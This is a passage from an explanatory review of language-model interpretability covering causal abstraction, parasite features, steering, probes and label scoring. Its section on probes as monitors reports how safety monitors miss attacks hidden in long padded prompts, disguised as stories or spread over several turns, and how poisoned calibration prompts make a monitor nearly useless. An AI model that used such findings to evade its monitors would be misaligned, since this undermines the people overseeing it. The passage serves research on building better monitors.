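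One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as one would expect if they were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal justification. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also learn part of the task themselves.

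The restriction would also hide any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. Researchers have found such encodings in small recurrent networks, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a non-linear encoding held a causal variable in a pretrained language model. The choice of map also affects where a variable appears to be encoded. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, the intermediate results seemed hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but non-linear maps recovered them equally well in every layer.

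Another reply is to test the map on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy on the name task was low, so it had largely memorised the names. MIB's private test for this task also uses unseen names. This is a good safeguard, but it works only if the new data differ from the old in what the map has memorised. In Sutter and colleagues' other experiments, the flexible maps did generalise to unseen test inputs.

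### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can fit a network even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as computing "a or b, but not both", or computing "a without b" and "b without a" separately and combining the results.

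Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that each reproduced XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 536 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 alignments.

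Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates.

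It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. A network with two binary inputs has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart. Language models receive far more varied inputs, which could rule out most of the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale but think that somebody has to show that it does. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

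The circuit counts also depend on a lenient test. Méloux and colleagues checked whether each circuit works alone, so a spare copy that the network hardly relies on would pass. A completeness test would probably reject many of the 85, because it also checks how the full network behaves when parts of the circuit are removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving a component out.

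They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Perhaps interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that allows prediction and control. That position is reasonable, but people who take it are grading explanations by predictive power or causal efficacy rather than faithfulness. Two explanations that give the same predictions on every test input may also differ on untested ones.

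### A false carry in two-digit addition

Linear maps can also produce false explanations, as *Parasite Features* shows for the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but rotations alone don't align its activations well with a carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible by also letting it stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. The swaps then changed the tens digit much more reliably, which would normally count as finding the carry.

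They then examined the two coordinates and found that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. A second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. The map had joined the two, so swapping in a value from the first direction pushed the activation along the second. They ran the same analysis on a variable the model does seem to use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In that case, the direction that separated the inputs could be aligned with the direction that changed the verb.

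Two further results count against the carry interpretation. The same kind of map could connect the first direction to changes of amounts other than ten, which a carry would never cause. Removing both dimensions from the activations lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects them. To show how little this requires, they found a map in another language model that made the gender of a subject control the number of the verb, so that "the man" went with "is" and "the woman" with "are". Both directions in a parasite feature may be active on ordinary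 inputs, so a check for unnatural activations could miss the problem. In the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, one of the two directions is dormant on such inputs.

The carry case is less certain than the gender case, because nobody knows in advance that the model doesn't carry. But a perfect score on swaps would not establish that it does. The better evidence came from testing what else should be true if the model used this variable to add, including what should happen when the variable is missing.

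### Faithful explanations that give no control

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that even the removal test has a weakness. Models can compensate for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the component, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it. McGrath and colleagues documented this self-repair in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda studied it further in 2024.

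In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers remove them, other heads that normally contribute little take over, and the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to the model's preference for "Mary". A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 2.8 when the main head is removed. On an ordinary run the whole preference comes from the main head, so any faithful explanation must include it. Yet removing it lowers the preference by only 0.2, so somebody who graded findings by the size of their effects would rank it near the bottom. An explanation that includes both heads correctly predicts the drop of 0.2, so it scores perfectly for faithfulness on this intervention even though the intervention barely changes the model's preference.

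This explanation does point to a way of changing the behaviour, which is to remove both heads. Strengthening the main head might also work, because self-repair happens when a head is removed. A faithful explanation is less useful for control if the computation is spread over many small parts. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. If that is true of Llama, a faithful account of how it adds 17 and 25 would list many small contributions, and changing any one of them might leave the answer at 42. The parasite feature can change the answer to 32, even though the model gets almost every sum right without it.

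## Predictive power and its gap from control

The parasite feature let researchers control a model's sums but did not describe how the model adds. Conversely, a probe sometimes reads a property from the activations almost perfectly, yet editing what it reads has little effect on the output. How much this counts against the probe depends on its purpose.

### Detecting, forecasting and predicting the effect of an edit

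A method has predictive power if its findings forecast behaviour on inputs not yet seen. In practice, researchers use "predict" for three different things. A probe may detect a property of the present input, such as whether a request concerns a cyberattack. It may forecast what the model will do later, such as refuse. Or a measurement may forecast the effect of an intervention, such as whether adding a certain vector will cause refusals. (Researchers also check whether a feature's label predicts when the feature fires, but that mainly tests whether people can understand the label.)

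Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that detecting a behaviour and forecasting it can require different probes. They studied four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and six behaviours, including complying with harmful requests and siding with a user who is in the wrong. After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish the response ten times and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. They then trained a linear probe to predict that frequency from the activations at the end of the sentence. The probe predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy across models and behaviours.

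A second probe, trained only on final answers, when the behaviour had either already happened or not, made much worse forecasts early in the reasoning and caught up only once the model began its answer. Training a probe to forecast a behaviour therefore requires examples from before it occurs. Kortukov and colleagues compared their forecasts only with random guesses and dataset averages, so a classifier that read the written reasoning might have done just as well.

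### The predict/control discrepancy

By 2024, several groups had found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, named this the predict/control discrepancy. A probe can easily pick up correlations that play no causal role, so they find the discrepancy unsurprising in itself, but they suggest that the way language models combine information could make it especially common.

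Suppose that a layer adds to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's activation:

new t = t + A × (previous t)

If v is the direction for toxic content, then after this layer v indicates that the current word is toxic, while Av indicates that the previous word was. An SAE would probably list these as two features, although both represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features, and they call the general problem feature multiplicity.

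In a simplified case, v is (1, 0) and Av is (0, 1), and the later layers score the chance of a toxic next word as 3 times the first entry plus the second. Researchers train a probe on the last word of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". The first entry is 0 for all these words, so the probe relies only on the second. The probe may predict toxic continuations well, but subtracting 1 from the second entry lowers the score by only 1, compared with 3 for the first entry. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this argument as speculation about what could happen in a real model.

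The discrepancy can also have a simpler cause that doesn't require echoes. Suppose that the average activations with and without a concept differ by (1, 1), but the first entry also varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for the second. A good probe gives little weight to the noisy entry. The standard formula for its direction divides each difference by that entry's variance, which gives (0.11, 1). If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along (1, 1), a push along the probe's direction has about 78 per cent of the effect of an equally long push along (1, 1).

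Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects heavily for that variation, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they chose strengths at which every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

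In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probing direction was. The best probing directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages (0.5 is chance). For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of averages, and a direction between the two steered better than either. Much of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, but the best probe was still not the best steering direction.

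Their probes came from the formula above, and ordinary trained probes might behave differently. For example, *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control when steering with regularised logistic probes. But it counts steering as successful when the probe gives the steered activation an extreme score, and adding enough of the probe's own direction almost guarantees that. Some cases needed a strength of up to 249, compared with medians of about 4 to 12. Better evidence comes from a separate test on the model's output, where the probe directions controlled sentiment more strongly than a rival method. That fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the discrepancy is smaller for sentiment than for truthfulness.

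### Medical errors that steering rarely corrected

The gap between prediction and control matters most when people hope to use a model's internal information to correct its mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had labelled 144 of the cases as hazardous, and the model identified 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45 per cent. A linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues call the difference of 53 percentage points between the AUROC and the sensitivity a "knowledge-action gap".

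They then tried to close the gap. In one method, they trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average levels in cases the model got right. In another, they averaged the activations for the hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and steered with the difference. They did this at layer 23, where the probe worked best, and ran a similar test at layer 22.

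| Intervention on Qwen | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, at normal or double level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best vector corrected 24 per cent of the misses and lost 6 per cent of the correct detections. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time to test a random direction as a control at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three misses and lost nine correct detections, so the vector's effect probably doesn't come only from disturbing the model.

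They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that people can adjust. On the cases written by a doctor, their best adjustment of hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, so adjusting the hazard concepts gave no useful control here, even in a model designed for it.

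The 53-point gap is much less certain than the steering results, because it is the difference between an AUROC and a sensitivity. Sensitivity, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold chosen for an alarm. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. It was 96 per cent for the probe and 70 per cent for the model's answers, a gap of 26 points, which is still large but about half the size.

The probe may also have learned something other than medical danger. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. Of the doctor's 200 cases, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. Simply calling every doctor-written case hazardous and every real message safe would give an AUROC of about 0.83 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, which is better than the model's. Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's performance within each source, or a text-only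 classifier's performance. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the lowest layer they tested, where the model has done little processing, so the probe may have relied mainly on vocabulary and style.

Some of the misses may also have been correct answers that were scored wrongly. Basu and colleagues scored the answers by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor", which didn't catch advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list of phrases raised the model's sensitivity from 45 to 73 per cent and cut the misses from 79 to 39. The researchers argue that the original list applied equally to steered and unsteered answers. But if about half of the original misses were correct answers in other words, steering could have appeared to correct some of them just by changing the wording.

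We can't conclude much about SAEs in general from the SAE result. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 activations, and it was barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at once. Setting random features didn't change any detection either, so the edits may have been too weak.

Finally, the vector they steered along had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous cases from harmless ones. Their experiment shows that several plausible edits corrected few errors, but not that the information the probe detected was useless for control.

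### Detection without correction in other tasks

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for hallucinations, false answers that models present as true. The study asked seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes to recognise wrong answers. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. Steering along the corresponding directions, at six strengths, never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

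This result is less surprising than it sounds, because steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and the smallest model answered only 13 per cent of the questions correctly. Roy and colleagues also steered at a single layer and only at the last token before the answer, which is a weak intervention. With more than 2,400 wrong answers in total, one would expect a stronger intervention to correct a few by luck.

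Sadeghi and Becker tried an easier goal for steering, which was to make three models decline to answer factual questions by steering them towards "unknown". For wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently when asked several times, steering raised the refusal rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. For wrong answers that the models kept repeating, it raised the rate by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even where the model had given one in another attempt, and random directions did so about as often. Whether a direction "controls" hallucination therefore depends on whether success means a correct answer or no answer.

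*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied a direction that may have had no behaviour to control. Research has found that people take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes open outcomes from settled ones. It ordered 91.1 per cent of new pairs correctly. But when they steered along it, the median change in the model's bets was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered.

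The direction didn't predict the bets either. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the reading and the change in the bet was 0.07. An earlier test in the study found that 25 models reacted to wins and losses, but not in the human pattern. Gemma may represent whether a loss is settled without using this to decide how much to bet. If so, a correct explanation would predict that steering fails. However, the steering test covered only one layer and applied the edit only at the last token.

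### Why readable information may give no control

These failures could have at least four causes, and each calls for a different experiment.

The model may not use the information. This is the most likely explanation for the bets, and it may apply to the triage probe if that probe learned to recognise the source of each case. Erasing the information, as in amnesic probing, is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding more.

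The model may instead store several copies of the information, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's argument, so that editing one leaves the others in place. Basu and colleagues favour this explanation of their SAE result and suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. They could test it by editing several layers at once. A simpler possibility, not yet ruled out, is that their edits were too small.

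A third possibility, for which there is good evidence, is that researchers used the wrong direction, layer or strength. Sadeghi and Becker obtained much stronger effects on truthfulness by moving away from the best probe, and Basu and colleagues' vector went from no net benefit at strength 1 to a net gain of 15 cases at strength 10. One failed vector is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour can't be steered.

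The last possibility is that steering itself is limited. Basu and colleagues suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models. To support that, they would need to show that much better edits also fail, but the trained edits in Wang and Veitch's truthfulness experiment suggest that better edits can succeed where simple averages don't. A narrower limit is more plausible. Adding one fixed vector may not be enough when the right change depends on the case, or when the model lacks the necessary fact.

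Kortukov and colleagues avoided some of these limits without editing activations. Their method has the model write several versions of its next sentence, uses a probe to forecast where each would lead, and keeps the most promising one. On Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of answers that favoured a quick reward from 26 to 77 per cent, or lowered it to 4 per cent. On gpt-oss-20b, adding vectors ruined almost every response in three of the six tests. In one of these, the refusal test, choosing sentences raised compliance from 16 to 43 per cent with no badly formatted answers.

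This kind of control is slower, because the model has to write sentences that are then discarded, and it can select only from what the model was already likely to write. But it weakens the case for using steering as the sole measure of control, because a probe whose direction steers badly may still predict well enough to control the model this way.

### Forecasting where steering works

If steering often fails for lack of the right layer or concept, a measurement that forecasts whether it will work would save much trial and error. The obvious candidate, how clearly a concept shows up in the activations, doesn't predict success. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between steering success and the distance separating positive and negative examples.

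Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, had more success with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to an earlier activation. For prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa measured how often the lens ranked the right word first at each layer, and how much steering towards one of the possible answers raised its probability. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the rank correlation between the best lens accuracy and the best steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. With Llama 8B, steering towards a continent raised its probability by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers had a lens accuracy below 0.05, and steering typically raised their probability by less than 0.01.

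By contrast, a trained probe classified the concepts with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early ones where steering had no effect. Billa's explanation is that the final conversion is roughly linear, so the effect of adding a vector d to an activation h is close to the effect of converting d on its own:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering works if C(d) favours the intended word. A probe needs only some difference between the two sets of activations, even one that doesn't point towards a word the model can produce.

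The correlation partly reflects concepts for which both numbers are near zero. When Billa excluded concepts with a lens accuracy below 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models, though it remained at 0.84 or higher in three others. The lens and the outcome are also closely related, since both concern the probability of a single word. It is less clear how to apply the measure to a concept like honesty, which doesn't correspond to any particular word. Still, the measure gives a testable prediction about an intervention, which is more informative than a list of vectors that happened to work.

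### Probes as monitors

A monitor is one of the clearest cases where prediction matters and steering doesn't. It only needs to raise an alarm, and a person or another system can then block the request, ask for a second check or stop the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe this way. Grading monitors by steering could lead to choosing worse ones, because the directions that Sadeghi and Becker found best for steering were considerably worse at detection.

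A monitor needs a low rate of false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it averages over every possible threshold. A monitor also has to work on inputs unlike its training examples and beat alternatives that are simpler or take less compute. In Roy and colleagues' study, the probability a model assigned to its own answer detected errors better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it could be used before the answer began, though it predicted errors only weakly at that point.

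In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When scoring the probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A probe costs very little to run because the model has already computed the activations, whereas having a second language model check every request could double the cost.

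A linear probe that averaged its readings over all the tokens missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks. It missed 99.1 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, such as those padded with computer code, because averaging diluted the few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes the highest reading from any stretch of ten tokens, and it missed only 3.0 per cent of the long attacks without having been trained on long prompts. However, taking the highest reading gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

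Other unfamiliar inputs remained difficult. The preferred probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively. Kramár and colleagues got the best results when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, and they did not need to know whether those probes could steer the model.

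*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful benefit, across 113 classification tasks, from adding SAE probes to five ordinary probing methods and choosing whichever method did best on validation data. The paper tested the idea that SAE features might cope better with unfamiliar inputs, because a probe built on a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidents of the training data. Adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse when examples were plentiful, and did not meaningfully improve it when data were scarce or unbalanced. In a direct comparison with mislabelled examples, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

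To test the probes on unfamiliar inputs, they changed the language of some texts, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. On these eight tasks, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the plain activations. One probe, for the phrase "living room", used eight features. According to their labels, one represented mentions of living rooms and another represented materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe on the changed texts. So some of the features had picked up accidents of the training data, much as an ordinary probe might. The SAEs date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but AxBench had also found SAEs far behind ordinary probes at detection.

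A monitor can also fail because the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the model but not the probe. In ten of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose to 15.1 per cent. In another comparison it fell by at least half, which made the monitor more permissive than intended. AUROC, which depends only on how the prompts are ranked, never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

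Developers can easily repair the monitor by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report it. But the stored prompts must be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the monitor caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts.

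*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors for AI agents, cites evidence that an accurate critic, with an AUROC of 0.94, can make agents less successful when its warnings trigger interventions. Developers therefore have to test the interventions as well as the warnings.

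## Understandability to people

When a monitor raises an alarm, a person often has to decide how to respond. A probe reading of 0.93 may be an excellent forecast, but the person can't tell from it what set off the alarm. An explanation's understandability depends on what people can do with it. For audits and oversight, they mainly need to predict what the model will do, notice its mistakes and decide whether to rely on it.

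An explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead people. When a model turns down a question that is too incomplete to answer, people who know the refusal direction as "refusal" will expect a high reading, while those who know it as "danger" will expect a low one. Both labels are clear, but at least one must be misleading because they lead people to expect opposite readings.

Two early papers set out distinctions that researchers still use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which lets people follow how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which give people useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. In the strictest case of transparency, a person could step through the whole calculation, which is infeasible for a language model. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez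 and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part. The most demanding tests have the intended users do their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Less demanding tests give people a simplified task, and the least demanding use a numerical proxy and no people. Most evidence about SAE labels comes from tests without people.

### Scoring labels without people

An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore use language models both to write the labels and to test them:

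1. A language model reads texts on which a feature was active and writes a label.
2. A language model receives the label and some further texts, and predicts where the feature fires.
3. Researchers compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

Bills and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using a model to predict how active the feature would be on each token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two versions that need less compute in 2024. In "detection", the model picks out the texts in which the feature fires. In "fuzzing", the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. If the label is "coffee", for example, it should accept a mark on "espresso" and reject one on "Tuesday".

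A high score means that a language model can use the label to predict when the feature fires. The score does not measure whether people can do the same, or whether the feature affects what the model being studied writes.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores would drop for models that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also ran the trained models on random noise instead of text, with fresh noise for every token, so that no word had the same representation twice. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama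 model write and test the labels.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

A random network can have features with accurate labels because it still receives real text. Every occurrence of "coffee" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers may preserve enough of this list for an SAE to find a feature that fires on that word. The label "the word coffee" would then be correct. To see how common such simple features were, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0,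 and one that divides its activity equally between "coffee", "tea", "latte" and "espresso" has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. But high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control, whose features fire on no consistent set of words, also had high entropy.

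The label scores still measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity, as intended. They are much weaker evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because a randomised network that can't write a sentence may score about as well. Heap and colleagues recommend always running the same test on a randomised model, though they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. The difference between the trained and randomised models' scores would be more informative than either alone, much as a probe's accuracy means more after subtracting the accuracy of a probe trained on random labels.

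### Readable features and steerable features

If features with good labels also steered well, researchers could grade SAEs by either criterion and get much the same ranking. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests this with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. The researchers measured understandability with an automated label score, the share of texts for which a language model correctly predicted whether the feature would fire. They measured steering with AxBench's score from 0 to 2, using 100 features from each SAE.

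They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τb, which is roughly the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, τb was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Excluding ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

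The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs:

| Features active per token | τb |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is statistically significant. The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Part of the overall link may therefore exist because sparsity affects both scores. Wrong labels could also inflate the link. If a feature's label is wrong, a language model will predict the feature's activity badly, and steering with the feature will produce something other than the labelled concept, which lowers both scores.

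The study also proposes a rule for choosing which features to steer with. It starts from the probabilities p that the model gives to the k likeliest next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

The researchers amplify one feature at a time, recalculate C, and prefer the features that change it most in either direction. They call the change ΔToken Confidence and interpret a lower C as greater confidence, but a more confident prediction can have a higher C. With k = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a C of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

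Without feature selection, the average steering scores in the three models were 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142. Choosing features by Arad and colleagues' output score raised them to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, and the new rule raised them to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. The paper reports a 52.52 per cent improvement over the output score, but these averages imply about 30 per cent. Averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs might explain the difference. The researchers also tried several groups of features from each ranking and kept the one that steered best, which may account for some of the gain. The new rule selects features by their effect on the output and doesn't use their labels, whereas a label score depends on which inputs activate the feature.

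The paper claims that the link between understandability and steering vanishes after this selection. Its evidence is a τb of −0.069 between label scores and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result suggests that label scores don't predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection, but they might still be related to how well the selected features steer. The correlation of 0.298 is better evidence, and it is too low for either score to replace the other.

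### People using steering to test their own explanations

Human studies of steering are rare. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had measured outcomes for users (*From Attribution to Action*, 2026). In one, 12 people tried out a tool for exploring concepts in language models, mainly to assess its usability. In the other, 190 people rated text that researchers had steered towards six emotions. They noticed the effect for five of the emotions, but the study didn't test whether steering helped anyone do a task better.

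Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for investigating CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool listed the SAE features that contributed most to a prediction, each with a description and some example images. A slider changed the activity of a feature from a to

a′ = a × (1 + m)

so m = −1 switched the feature off and m = 1 doubled it. In one task, words written over a picture had misled CLIP. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved its predictions towards lower-status jobs. The participants first had to explain the errors without the slider, and then they could use it.

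Before they had the slider, all eight participants reasoned from associations, for example guessing that CLIP had recognised the text. Once they had it, all eight tested hypotheses by changing a feature and watching the prediction, and six stated their hypothesis first. Without the slider, two participants strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. With it, six based their trust on how the model responded. Three still worried that changing one feature might affect others, and three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction works elsewhere.

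This is decent evidence that steering helps people question an explanation instead of just finding it convincing. It is also evidence that people can control a model without understanding it. Every participant corrected both errors, but two did so in the first task without identifying the feature responsible. One of them hadn't recognised the problem, and got the right prediction on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching what happened. Only one of the eight correctly understood what the slider did. Graded by successful corrections, the tool would get full marks, even though the participants' understanding varied a great deal.

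The tasks were easy, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge, because the written words and the change of gender were visible in the images. Every participant also used the slider second, so some of the change in their reasoning may have come from practice. Nobody asked the participants to predict what CLIP would do with new images, which would have tested their understanding more directly. The feature descriptions, the part that automated scoring evaluates, confused four of the eight participants, while seven found the example images useful.

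### Explanations and better decisions

Larger experiments with simpler models suggest that people can get better at one of the abilities that make up understanding without getting better at the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw a simple model with all its weights, and others saw only a model's inputs and outputs. Those who saw the simple model with its weights were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

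Bansal and colleagues found a related problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People advised by an AI system made better decisions than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

Labarta and colleagues suggest that whether explanations improve or harm decisions depends on how faithful they are. Other factors must matter too, because the weights shown in the apartment experiment were an exact account of how the model worked. Feature labels for a language model are much less exact, and there is little evidence so far on whether they improve decisions. A study would have to measure the decisions themselves, since people who feel they understand a model may trust it more without making better decisions.

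### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

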